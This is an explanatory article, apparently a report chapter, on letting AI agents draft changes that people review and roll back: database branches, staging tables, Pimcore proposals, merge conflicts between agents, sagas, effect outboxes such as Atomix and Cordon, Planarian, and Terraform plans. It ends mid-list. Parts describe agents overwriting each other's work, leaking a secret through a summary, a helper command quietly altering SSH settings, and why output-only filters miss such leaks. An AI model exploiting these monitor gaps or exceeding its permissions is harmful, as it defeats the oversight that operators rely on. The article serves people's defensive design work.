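Dolt's ability to merge branches comes with slower reads. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one, but Dolt's reads were up to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Part of Neon's delay came from the network, because Ang and colleagues used its hosted service but ran Dolt themselves. They tested the databases on five kinds of agent work, including software development and a simulation with 1,000 branches, and no database finished all five within two hours.

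Those workloads represent future agents that explore very widely. There is already some sign of this. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than people did and rolled back 50 times more often, though it doesn't explain how these were counted. A shop that wants to test one index needs only one branch, which any of these systems can provide.

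#### Branches in a data lakehouse

A lakehouse stores a company's analytical data in cloud files and presents them as tables. Programs called pipelines compute new tables from old ones, and a pipeline that fails halfway can leave a new version of one table beside an old version of another. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, describe how their company's product, Bauplan, prevents this. Each run reads production data but writes its tables to a branch. If every step succeeds, Bauplan merges all the new tables at once. If any step fails, users keep reading the old tables.

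When an agent repairs a pipeline, Bauplan adds a check before the merge. The data's owner writes a function that examines the branch and returns yes or no. The owner can also withhold the agent's permission to merge, so that a person has to merge the changes. Tagliabue and Greco tried this on a pipeline they had broken with incompatible versions of two software libraries. Some models repaired it and others failed, but the failed attempts didn't damage production. This was a vendor's demonstration with one kind of fault, and they don't present it as a benchmark. The function also catches only the errors that the owner thought of.

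Bauplan had to build this protection because it separates storage from computing and runs code in several languages. An ordinary database keeps several versions of its rows so that each transaction has a consistent view, but Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025) argue in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* that this technique doesn't carry over directly to such a system. Rebuilding it is hard to get right, and *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) reports that a formal model of Bauplan turned up subtle counterexamples involving the visibility of these temporary branches.

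### Staging tables and provisional records

Copying a whole database is excessive when the agent only needs to add or correct some records. A staging table is an extra table in the live database that holds proposed rows until someone approves them and a script copies them into the real table. Applications don't normally read the staging table, so a mistake there does no harm. But the real table's triggers and uniqueness rules don't take effect until the copying starts, so a duplicate customer number can pass review and then fail to copy.

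A provisional record goes straight into the real table, marked "draft" in a status column. Reviewers see it in the application they already use and approve it with a single change of status, but every report, search and automatic workflow has to check that status. The shop's agent enters its notice to the support team this way. If the help desk has a trigger that emails the team about every new notice without checking for drafts, the email goes out when the agent saves the draft. Uniqueness rules apply at once, which exposes duplicates early but also lets a forgotten draft block a genuine record with the same number.

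| | Database branch | Staging table | Provisional record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the draft? | Anyone with access to the branch | Anyone with access to that table | Anyone who can read the live table, unless the application hides drafts |
| Triggers and workflows | The branch runs its own copies | Those of the real table run when the script copies the rows | They run as soon as the agent saves, unless they check the status |
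| Identifiers and uniqueness | Checked only within the branch; its new numbers can clash with production's | Checked when the script copies the rows | Checked at once; the draft uses up a real number |
| When does it expire? | After a set time, if the provider offers this | When somebody deletes it | When somebody deletes it |
| Can it hold a new index? | Yes | No | No |

#### Pimcore's proposals

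Pimcore, a platform on which companies manage product data and web pages, combines these methods. Pimcore's *HITL Proposals* ("human in the loop") lists ten types of proposal, including changes to existing records, new records, tags, documents and the definitions of which fields a record has. Each kind of write has one tool that proposes the change and another that makes it directly. The proposal tools and the direct-write tools are in separate groups, so an agent with access only to the proposal tools can't change live data.

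When the agent proposes a change, Pimcore checks it, stores it in a separate table and returns only an ID to the model. The reviewer's screen and the program that applies the change both read the stored version. The model never has to repeat the data, so it can't drop a field from a long list. Only the user whose chat produced the proposal can see it. Even administrators can't, unless an unattended agent made the proposal. Pimcore assigns those proposals to the people responsible for the agent.

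Pimcore creates new records only after the user approves them, and the user can then publish them or save them unpublished. If the user chooses "Save as draft" for a proposal that covers several kinds of data, Pimcore keeps changes to existing pages and product records as drafts. Images and other files have no draft state, so Pimcore saves changes to their descriptive data outright.

Before it publishes several new records, Pimcore checks that each has its mandatory values and valid links. The check misses duplicates of values that must be unique and errors in a company's own code that runs on saving. These errors appear partway through publishing, when some of the records already exist. Pimcore then marks the proposal as partially applied and lists the records it created. Changes to definitions can also stop partway. Pimcore can't undo the steps that succeeded, but it offers to have the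 agent propose the remaining ones.

Proposals have no fixed expiry date, but users can't apply one after someone deletes the chat that produced it or Pimcore clears out that chat as old. They can then only discard the proposal or continue it in a new chat, where the agent has to propose the change again.

#### A buffer for new records

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a simpler arrangement at a cleaning company. Employees upload forms when they finish a job, and an agent decides whether each form updates an existing record or needs a new one. A wrong decision can overwrite a good record and affect what people get paid. CJ Combs, the consultant who set up the system, later added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer. If this agent finds duplicates or signs of overwriting, an employee gets a notification and can undo the mistake.

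Combs's buffer resembles a staging table, but the word "undo" and IT Brew's comparison with a backup folder suggest that the first agent may already have changed the live record. The employee also reviews a change only if the second agent detects a problem. A stricter version would hold every overwrite until the employee had compared the old and new records. This would add work for the employee, but only on forms that replace existing data.

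### When two drafts collide

Suppose the shop asks a second agent to speed up the monthly sales report, and the agent gives each database connection more memory for sorting. The server has 8,000 megabytes available for sorting, so the shop has a rule that the number of connections times the memory for each must not exceed that figure. Both agents start from the same configuration file and test their drafts against the rule.

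| Version | Connections | Memory for each | Total | Within 8,000 MB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 16 MB | 1,600 MB | Yes |
| First agent's draft | 300 | 16 MB | 4,800 MB | Yes |
| Second agent's draft | 100 | 64 MB | 6,400 MB | Yes |
| Both together | 300 | 64 MB | 19,200 MB | No |

If the release service simply copied each agent's file into place, the second copy would set the limit back to 100 and nobody would get a warning. *S-Bus* (2026) tested this kind of overwriting by having four agents write to one shared entry, and updates disappeared silently in all 20 trials.

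Git does better because it performs a three-way merge. It compares both drafts with the version they started from and keeps each change that appears in only one of them. It reports a conflict if both drafts changed the same line, or if one deleted a file that the other edited. The shop's two settings are on widely separated lines, so Git combines them without a conflict and produces the result in the last row of the table.

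Conflicts that Git does report are common. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, merged 716 pairs of agents' pull requests that had been open at the same time. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs from the same product, such as two from OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of the pairs from different products. The pairs from different products came from only 115 projects, which may differ from the rest in other ways. In about 42% of the conflicts, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, or both had created the same new file. Drafts also conflict with the main line. Xu and colleagues cite a rate of 27.67% from *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of agents' pull requests.

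None of these figures includes a case like the shop's. Xu and colleagues distinguish textual conflicts, which Git reports, from build conflicts, where the merged program no longer compiles, and semantic conflicts, where it runs but the two changes contradict each other. The researchers measured only textual conflicts, so the pairs that merged cleanly may still contain build or semantic conflicts.

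The most direct remedy is to test the combination. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one project, merges other agents' changes into an agent's copy and runs a checking command there before the agent commits. If the check fails, the commit stops before it changes any shared files. In the shop, the first draft would go through and the second would fail the memory rule. The check works because the shop wrote that rule as a test. If the test instead opened 300 connections and ran light queries on them, the second draft would pass, and the server would run out of memory on the day of the sales report.

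Under the BranchFS rule, the first agent's commit would invalidate the second draft. That is safe, but it throws away good work when the two agents had different tasks. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a less drastic system called STORM, which gives every file a version number. When an agent tries to write, STORM checks whether any file the agent has read has changed since. If so, it rejects the write and returns a diff. The second agent would learn that the limit is now 300 and could settle for 24 megabytes per connection, for a total of 7,200. STORM would catch the problem even if the two settings were in separate files, provided the second agent had read both.

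Two drafts can interfere even when they change different things, because one agent may have read something that the other then changes. *CoAgent* reports such a case from a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. One agent was replacing a faulty software version in every service where it found it. Another was preparing a canary release, a small trial copy of one service, and gave the copy the version that service was running. The first agent had listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second had read the version before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and was ready to receive customers at the next release.

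If either agent had finished before the other began, the trial copy would have ended up with the good version. *CoAgent* counts a result as correct if agents working at the same time leave the system as if they had worked one after another in some order. It notifies an agent when something the agent relied on has changed and lets the agent repair the affected steps. On ten tasks chosen to cause conflicts, it came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents in turn and was 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed.

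*CoAgent* lets agents write to the live system immediately and undoes the writes that turn out wrong, on the grounds that nobody can copy a running cluster or a production database and merge the copy back. This is only partly true of databases, since Neon can copy one and Dolt can also merge the copy back. A team that stages its changes can get the same guarantee more simply but more slowly. It promotes one draft at a time, and each agent whose draft is still waiting reads the new state, revises the draft if necessary and tests it again. This takes a few minutes with two drafts, but with dozens of agents the queue becomes a reason to give them tasks that don't depend on the same settings.

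## Holding back messages and calls to outside services

Copies and branches can hold an agent's edits because the edited data stays on machines the company controls. An e-mail leaves those machines, so restoring a snapshot can't retract it and may erase the sender's record of sending it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly points out that reverting a file does not retract a release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has copied.

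Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to undo the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The shop's old connection limit can meet all three. The notice to the support team fails the third as soon as it arrives, and a payment usually fails the second as well, because the money comes back only if the recipient cooperates.

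A system can let an agent's messages and calls to outside services go through and keep a second action ready to make up for them, or it can hold them back until the task has passed its checks.

### Sagas and compensating actions

A saga pairs each step of a long process with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, that runs if a later step fails. Garcia-Molina and Salem designed the saga in *SAGAS* (1987) to keep long-running work from holding database resources that shorter transactions need. Other work may run between the steps, so people can see and use a result that a compensating action later undoes.

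*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. In its example, an agent books a flight and a hotel, and then the car rental fails. RAC has logged every call. It first repeats the failed call if the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, using the confirmation numbers in its log. It works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

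An earlier system, *SagaLLM* (2025), can also compensate a single operation or a whole workflow. Perera and colleagues object that it relies on a language model to choose the compensating actions and fill in their details, so a model's mistake can also spoil the clean-up. RAC uses a model to find a compensating action only when no developer has named one.

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. But an e-mail tool may have no such action because nobody can unsend an e-mail. RAC would then skip the e-mail during the rollback.

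### The effect outbox

An effect outbox avoids this problem by holding the e-mail in a queue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines such a queue with compensation. Each tool gets an adapter, a small program that intercepts calls to the tool and handles them according to their effect. A hotel reservation goes through immediately, and the agent receives the hotel's real confirmation. If the agent then sends a confirmation e-mail, the adapter holds it and replies only that the message is queued. Atomix releases the e-mail if the whole task succeeds; otherwise, it cancels the reservation and discards the e-mail.

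Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with other methods in 500 trials where the task failed and no e-mail should have gone out. Sagas sent the e-mail in 400 of these trials and Atomix in none. This difference follows almost from the definitions, since a saga has no step for holding a message back. Two other methods that held messages did as well as Atomix, though they needed more code for each tool. In another 500 trials where the task succeeded, every method delivered the e-mail.

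The outbox depends on somebody classifying the tools correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the e-mail tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted e-mails went out. Tools can be hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools and labelled 115 of them irreversible. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat this level of agreement as a measure of accuracy, but it shows how much a rating depends on what counts as an effect.

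Notifications are one cause of disagreement. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a tool that edits a record counts as reversible if somebody can restore the record, even if the edit sends e-mails to the record's followers. An outbox that relied on this rating would let those e-mails out. The shop would have this problem if its help desk e-mailed the support team whenever anybody saved a notice. A sensible default is to hold every call whose effects nobody has described. Waghmare and Sufi likewise put unknown tools in their strictest class.

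#### Sending a message exactly once

Releasing a held call can also go wrong. Suppose the outbox sends a payment request and the bank carries it out, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The outbox then has no record of whether the payment went through, and if it resends the request, the bank may pay twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created this situation in 12 business workflows, such as subscription renewals and wire transfers. Agents that simply tried again caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials. The main tests used two small Llama models, and the fault occurred every time, so the 53% figure is not an estimate of how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

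The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request so that the server doesn't carry out the same request twice. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, keys prevented all duplicates on the three services that supported them. But the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45%, because six of the twelve services had no protection against duplicates and the keys had no effect there. *Agent libOS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier systems, that a log on the agent's side is not enough by itself to make outside calls safe to repeat. A company should therefore check whether a payment service supports idempotency keys before letting an agent use it.

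### Cordon: checking the whole task

An outbox also needs a rule for which messages to release. Many agent products approve tool calls one at a time, but *Cordon* describes a task in which each call looks acceptable by itself and the combination is not. An agent investigating an outage reads the application's logs, summarises the failures, writes a note on the repair and prepares a message for the engineers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each call looks acceptable because the agent needs to read the logs and the team expects a message. But the logs contain an API key (a password that programs use), and the summary may include it when it is posted to the chat.

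Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction, even if it takes many rounds with the model. It intercepts the agent's tool calls and handles them in three phases:

1. Prepare. The agent's file changes go into shadow state, a private view of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes there, and nobody else does. Messages and outside calls go into the effect outbox.
2. Validate. Cordon checks the file changes and the waiting messages together, along with where their contents came from and what the agent has permission to do.
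3. Commit or abort. If everything passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the changes, cancels the messages and keeps a record for auditors.

Each outbox entry contains the destination, the content, the results it draws on, its approval state, an idempotency key and a status. For the shop's notice, the entry would name the support team as the destination and link the text to the test results behind it. The status would stay "pending" until Cordon released or cancelled the notice.

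#### A secret that passes through a summary

To know where a message's contents came from, Cordon keeps a lineage graph, a record of which result came from which. It builds the graph from the tool calls as they happen and doesn't rely on the model to remember its sources. In the outage example, this works as follows:

1. The agent reads the log. Cordon gives the result an identifier and a label showing that it contains a secret.
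2. The agent summarises the log. Cordon links the summary to the log and treats it as derived from a secret, even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.
3. The agent prepares the Slack message. Cordon places it in the outbox and links it to the summary.
4. Cordon validates the task. It finds the path below and checks whether the agent may send material derived from this secret to that channel. If not, the message doesn't go out.

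$$o_{\text{log}} \rightarrow o_{\text{summary}} \rightarrow e_{\text{slack}}$$

Here o stands for a result and e for an outside effect. A filter that scans outgoing text would catch the key if the summary quoted it exactly, but could miss it in encoded form. *Cordon* gives a general reason. Let H be the history of a task, and let π_M(H) be the part of it that a safeguard M can observe. Suppose that H breaks the rules, another history H′ does not, and

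$$\pi_M(H) = \pi_M(H')$$

Then M can't reliably tell which of the two to stop. For example, two agents may each write a chat message containing the phrase "blue heron 42", which one copied from a secret log and the other from a public manual. A filter that reads only the messages has to treat them alike.

Tracking lineage can hold back harmless messages, because a summary that leaves out the key still counts as derived from a secret. Somebody then has to approve the message while the engineers wait to hear about the outage. The method also fails if nothing identifies the key in the log as a secret.

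The case also shows how a task can fail each of Cordon's three conditions for a commit. The task is not valid while the path leads to a channel that isn't allowed to receive the secret. Its outside effects are not all staged if a tool has already sent something on its own. Its local changes are not recoverable if a command changed a file outside the shadow state.

Cordon releases held messages at the commit. The shop wants to hold its notice longer, until checks show that the live database has handled a busy period without time-outs, so it would have to make the notice a separate task that starts after those checks.

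If Cordon crashes during release, it keeps unsent messages in the outbox. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it marks the message for audit or compensation. This is a good rule for payments, where a duplicate does more harm than a delay, but it is stricter than necessary for the support notice, since a second copy would only annoy people.

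#### What a test set built by the developers can show

Cordon's developers tested it on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine types of existing defence with five kinds of risk. In one, a routine-looking helper command also changed the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted far too many files.

| Protection | Stopped before the commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
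|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters imitating existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The developers wrote the workflows, the rules that define a violation and the adapters that represent the competing defences. They also chose risks that a safeguard can detect only by connecting several steps, as Cordon does. The test is good evidence that Cordon works as designed and that checking calls separately misses some violations. It is much weaker evidence about how commercial products would perform or how often such cases occur in ordinary work. Even if the workflows had been a random sample, 45 successes out of 45 would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

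Because every workflow was risky, the test couldn't measure false alarms either. The developers separately ran ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, and agents completed about as many with Cordon as without it. But the developers didn't report how many unnecessary approvals those tasks required, which would matter to a company deciding whether its staff could tolerate the system.

When a reviewer approved every request, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 seconds without protection. The 31.4 seconds include the wait for approval, so the reviewer must have responded within seconds. Workflows would take much longer if the reviewer were away. When the reviewer rejected the risky step, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early.

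Cordon also rolled back failed work in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials of scripted failures. It left no stray file changes, and the task could resume every time. Git's reset and clean commands took 21.74 milliseconds, and the task could resume in only 12 of the 15 trials because Git doesn't restore all file permissions. Cordon is faster partly because it does some bookkeeping before a failure. More importantly, these trials measured discarding changes to files, not retrieving a message.

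According to *Cordon*, the system's guarantees cover only calls that pass through it and effects that it can observe. An unsupported plugin may send data, and Cordon can't stop it. Cordon can hold a call that would create the index on the shop's live database, but after releasing the call, it can't roll back the index as it would a file.

### Planarian: acting first and keeping a way back

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to the saga's approach of letting remote changes happen immediately. Its system saves the sandbox's files and running programs together with the current position in a log of remote calls. To return to that point, it applies compensating actions for all later remote calls, latest first, and restores the local state. If it restored only the local state, an agent's report on its database changes could disappear while the changes remained.

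A proxy makes the database calls reversible. It wraps each SQL statement, the command that reads or changes a database, in a single transaction with three steps:

1. Save the current contents of the rows that the statement will change or delete.
2. Run the statement.
3. Record which rows it affected.

Planarian uses the saved contents to restore changed and deleted rows, and the final record to remove added ones. The proxy rejects any request that it can't make reversible. The prototype supports only SQL, so it would reject an e-mail or a payment. This is safer than RAC's assumption that such a call has no effect, but a task that has to send a message needs another way to send it.

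After a rollback, Planarian keeps the agent's conversation intact and tells the agent which state is now current and what happened in earlier attempts. Without this information, the agent might rely on a file that no longer exists or repeat the mistake that led to the rollback.

Guo and colleagues measured the added time by replaying recorded agent sessions. It was 1% on nine system administration tasks, under 3% on 16 software building and configuration tasks, and 3% on 50 database tasks. The added time is small partly because Planarian can take snapshots while the agent waits for the language model. These tests don't show whether agents did better administration work with rollback available.

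The largest reported improvement, a 15-fold increase in score, comes from the video game Mario, where the agent could return to a saved point after its character died. Scores rose 1.4-fold in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Taking snapshots without allowing rollback also raised scores somewhat, perhaps by changing the games' timing. Unlike an agent working on a live shop, an agent playing a game gets an immediate signal when it fails and can replay a scene without affecting anyone else.

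Planarian's guarantee assumes nobody else changes or depends on the same remote data. That is reasonable for an agent's own test database but not for a shop's live one. If the agent changes the stock level of a product and a customer then buys the last item, restoring the saved row would put the item back on sale.

### "Agentic Transaction": a broader definition with narrower tests

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) extends the guarantees of database transactions to agents. Under its definition, a task's effects become visible only after all its required steps and checks succeed. If any of them fails, the system rolls back whatever it can and compensates for the rest. The definition explicitly includes outside actions, so it would cover both the shop's index and its notice.

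The system is a data-analysis agent that repeatedly explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If a result fails validation, the system discards that step and retries it up to twice. Validation combines program errors, a language model's criticism and a small model's estimate of how well the evidence supports the code.

Sun and colleagues tested the agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. It scored 74.6, compared with 64.0 for Claude Code using the same Qwen model. The difference is 10.6 percentage points, not the 10.6% improvement they report. With the stronger GLM-5.2 model, the difference was only 3.2 points. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when failed steps remained in the agent's workspace and memory, which suggests that removing them helps.

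Analysing data files involves no e-mails or payments, so none of this tests the part of the definition that concerns outsiders. Validation based on a model's confidence also suits analysis better than payments, because an unnecessary retry in an analysis wastes some computing time, while a wrong approval could send money to the wrong account.

The designs differ most clearly in how they treat a task that both updates a remote database and sends an e-mail:

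| Design | Database update | E-mail |
|---|---|---|
| RAC (Perera and colleagues) | Runs at once, with a compensating action if a later step fails | Goes out at once |
| Atomix (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Runs at once, with a compensating action if the task fails | Waits until the task succeeds |
| *Cordon* | Waits until the task passes validation | Waits until the task passes validation |
| Planarian (Guo and colleagues) | Runs at once, and the proxy can restore the rows | The prototype refuses it |

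### When the agent needs the real reply

Suppose the shop's hosting plan allows only 200 connections, so the agent has to order a larger plan before it can raise the limit to 300. The provider's reply will contain the new server's memory size, which the agent needs to finish the configuration. If the order waits in an outbox, the agent learns only that the order is queued. It can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the memory size, but it would have to guess any setting that does.

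Atomix would place the order immediately if the shop could cancel it, even for a fee. The agent would then get a real reply, but the shop would also have a real order before anyone had checked the rest of the task. Some services offer a better arrangement called try-confirm-cancel. The first request makes a reservation and returns its details, and a second request confirms or cancels it. The outbox can hold the confirmation while the agent works with the details, but only if the provider supports this arrangement.

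If the order can't be cancelled, the shop has to split the task. The administrator approves the order first, and the agent drafts the new configuration after the reply arrives. The shop then loses the guarantee that either the whole task takes effect or none of it does. If the higher limit fails its tests, the shop still has to pay for the larger plan. A simulated provider could supply a reply for testing, but the memory figure in that reply would also be invented.

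### When the compensating action fails

A hotel may refuse a cancellation because the deadline has passed, or its booking service may be down. RAC reports the failure to the user. In its published pseudocode, it also stops the rollback there, so it doesn't go on to cancel the flight. A safer version would attempt every cancellation that doesn't depend on the failed one, then give the user a list of the bookings that remain.

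Atomix marks such effects as "unresolved" and passes them to an operator. Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 customer service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault at each call. The faults included failures during compensation. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind, while a saga and several other methods completed at most 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work completed 53%, and the difference from Atomix is not meaningful on 30 tasks. But that method had sent 200 of the 500 unwanted e-mails in the earlier test.

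An outbox can also fail halfway. If a task has to send two messages and the second fails permanently, nobody can take back the first. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that software above the two services can't prevent this, because the services would have to agree on a joint commit, which ordinary e-mail and web services don't offer. The shop can reduce the harm by first sending the message that is more likely to fail.

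Compensating actions therefore need testing before an agent relies on them. Sah and colleagues list five points where a fault can occur but test only three, and failure during compensation is not among them. Many agent systems have no rollback to test. It was the rarest capability in the *Always-On Agents* survey, appearing in only 27 of 435 works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise identifies rollback as where current production systems fall furthest short of its design.

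For the shop, the compensating action for the new index is to drop it. In PostgreSQL, an ordinary drop has to wait for queries that are using the table, so it may be slow during the busy hour when the administrator needs it. The administrator should test the drop under load in the staging environment and decide in advance how long to wait for it.

### When somebody has already acted on the message

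Suppose the support team receives the notice too early and tells 40 customers that ordering works again. The new limit then causes problems, and the administrator restores the old one. A correction reaches the support team but not the customers, who are still trying to order. The team has to contact them separately, which it can do only if it kept a list of the customers it told.

*Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a test result later proves wrong, the shop can then find each message that relied on it and who received it, though its records don't show whom those recipients told.

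Undoing the original action can also damage what others have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by somebody else, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its original state but erased the later edit. A three-way merge kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve. In their database tests, dropping a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state but also deleted a row added later. A compensating action should therefore check for later changes first, and stop if it finds any.

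Even a successful cancellation can leave somebody worse off. Atomix reserves a hotel room before the rest of the trip is certain. If that is the last room, the hotel may turn another guest away, and cancelling the reservation later frees the room but doesn't bring that guest back.

Holding the message prevents this kind of harm only if somebody finds the mistake before the message goes out. A longer hold gives more time for that, but it also leaves outsiders acting on old information for longer. If the shop holds its notice for a day, the support team will spend that day telling customers that the time-outs continue.

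## Change plans for infrastructure and configuration

For servers, networks and database settings, many companies have the agent describe the desired result and use a program to work out the calls, whereas an outbox holds calls the agent has already chosen. A reviewer can read the program's list of planned changes before any of them are made.

A desired-state configuration is a set of files that list which resources should exist and how each should be set up. A resource is anything a cloud provider supplies, such as a server, a database or a firewall rule. Running a script of commands twice, or on a system that somebody has since altered, may have unexpected results. A desired-state file for the shop, however, contains only a line that gives the connection limit as 300. If the live limit is 100, the program that applies the file raises it to 300, and if the limit is already 300, the program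 does nothing.

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform, the program that deleted Grigorev's course platform, has one command that previews changes and another that makes them. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, documentation from the company that develops Terraform, the preview involves three steps:

1. Terraform reads the live version of each resource in its own record and brings the record up to date.
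2. It compares the configuration files with the record.
3. It proposes the actions that would make the live resources match the files.

HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains why Terraform needs a record called the state. The configuration files may call a server "foo" while its Amazon ID is "i-abcd1234", and the state connects the two names. Early prototypes used labels on the resources instead, but some resources can't carry labels. The state also lists which resources depend on which. If somebody removes a server and its network from the files, the files no longer show that the server must be deleted first, so Terraform takes the order from the state.

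Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources missing from its record. The proposed action therefore depends on all three sources:

| In the files? | In the record? | In the live system? | What Terraform proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Create it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, but with a different setting | Alter it, or delete and recreate it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delete it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Create it again |
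| Yes | No | Yes | Create a second one, which may fail if the name is taken |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing |

By default, Terraform's "apply" command computes a new plan, prompts for approval, and then makes the changes. If given a saved plan, it makes only the changes in that plan, without prompting. A saved plan suits staging better because the release service carries out exactly what the administrator approved, but the administrator has to approve the plan before "apply" runs.

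A saved plan contains secrets. In an example from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the screen shows a password only as "(sensitive value)", but the plan file contains it in plain text. The shop should therefore keep the file out of the agent's sandbox and show reviewers only the screen output.

Computing a plan also carries some risk. Terraform needs credentials to read the live system, and the configuration can make it run other programs while it plans. An agent that writes the configuration can therefore choose those programs. The service that computes plans should have read-only credentials and run in its own sandbox.

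### A plan for the orders database

Suppose the shop hosts its orders database on Amazon's cloud and describes it in Terraform files. While raising the limit, the agent notices that the database isn't encrypted and turns encryption on. Terraform produces this plan, shown here in simplified form:

```
  # aws_db_parameter_group.orders will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_db_parameter_group" "orders" {
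      ~ max_connections = "100" -> "300"   (pending-reboot)
    }

  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ address           = "orders.example" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

In a Terraform plan, "+" marks a resource that Terraform would create, "-" one it would delete, and "~" one it would change in place. "-/+" marks a resource that Terraform would delete and then replace with a new one.

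It is safest to read the plan's last line first. The shop asked to change one setting, so "1 to destroy" is reason enough to stop. The phrase "forces replacement" shows which edit is responsible. Terraform can't turn on encryption for an existing database of this kind, so it would delete the orders database and create an empty, encrypted one. In the Git diff, the same edit only changes "false" to "true" and looks like an improvement, so reviewers need to see the plan as well as the diff.

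PostgreSQL applies a new connection limit only when it restarts, and "pending-reboot" means that Terraform won't restart it. The apply can therefore succeed while the database still accepts only 100 connections. The administrator has to schedule the restart, which briefly interrupts orders.

The index doesn't appear in the plan because these files describe the database server, not the tables inside it. The administrator has to review the agent's index script separately.

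### What a plan leaves out

"Known after apply" stands for a value that doesn't exist yet. HashiCorp's example is a resource that needs another resource's ID, which the provider assigns only on creation. In the shop's plan, the unknown value is the new database's address, so the administrator can't tell from the plan whether the shop's software would still find the database.

Cloud Posse, a company that builds cloud infrastructure, explains that people can approve a plan without seeing the exact details of every change. Terraform ordinarily won't produce a plan if it can't determine how many resources to create. A plan can therefore leave out some of a resource's contents, but it still shows that Terraform will create the resource.

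Terraform is stricter about values it does know. According to HashiCorp's guide for Terraform plugin developers, Terraform reports an error if the result of an update does not match the planned value. By then, the provider has already made the change.

A plan predicts what a change will do but doesn't test it. When planning, Terraform doesn't open 300 connections to see whether the server has enough memory for them, or check whether Amazon has a larger server available. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* describes a failure that no plan could show. Terraform creates a resource, checks for it and can't find it, often because the record of it hasn't yet reached all of the provider's systems. If an apply fails partway, Terraform leaves the completed changes in place. Some faults appear only when a change runs, so teams also try changes in a staging environment.

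### Previews in Kubernetes and CloudFormation

Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, also works from desired-state files. Its server-side dry run sends a changed file to the live control server. The server checks the sender's permissions, fills in default values and applies the company's own rules, as it would for a real request. It then returns the result without saving it. Kubernetes rejects the dry run if one of those rules might have side effects and isn't marked as safe for dry runs.

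A dry run tests more of the real process than a Terraform plan does, because the production control server processes the request. But it stops before anything starts running, so it can't show whether any machine has room for the new version of a program or whether that version will crash.

Permissions are a bigger problem for staging because Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change. An agent that can preview a change to production can therefore also make it. A company should have a separate service perform the dry run and send the agent the result.

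Amazon's CloudFormation can save a preview of an update as a change set, which lists the resources the update would add, modify or remove. For each modified resource, it shows whether replacement is required, not required or required only under certain conditions. Creating a change set and executing it require different permissions, so an agent can be allowed to create change sets but not execute them.

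An ordinary CloudFormation change set compares the new files with the previous files, not with the live system, so it can miss a change somebody made by hand. Amazon added a version in late 2025 that also checks the live resources. If an update fails, CloudFormation normally returns resources to their earlier configuration, but this doesn't restore data that a successful replacement has deleted.

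### Automatic checks on the plan

Terraform can convert a saved plan into a structured format that other programs can read, so the shop can have a program check every plan against its rules before the administrator sees it. HashiCorp's Sentinel and the open-source Open Policy Agent are common tools for this.

The shop might begin with three rules:

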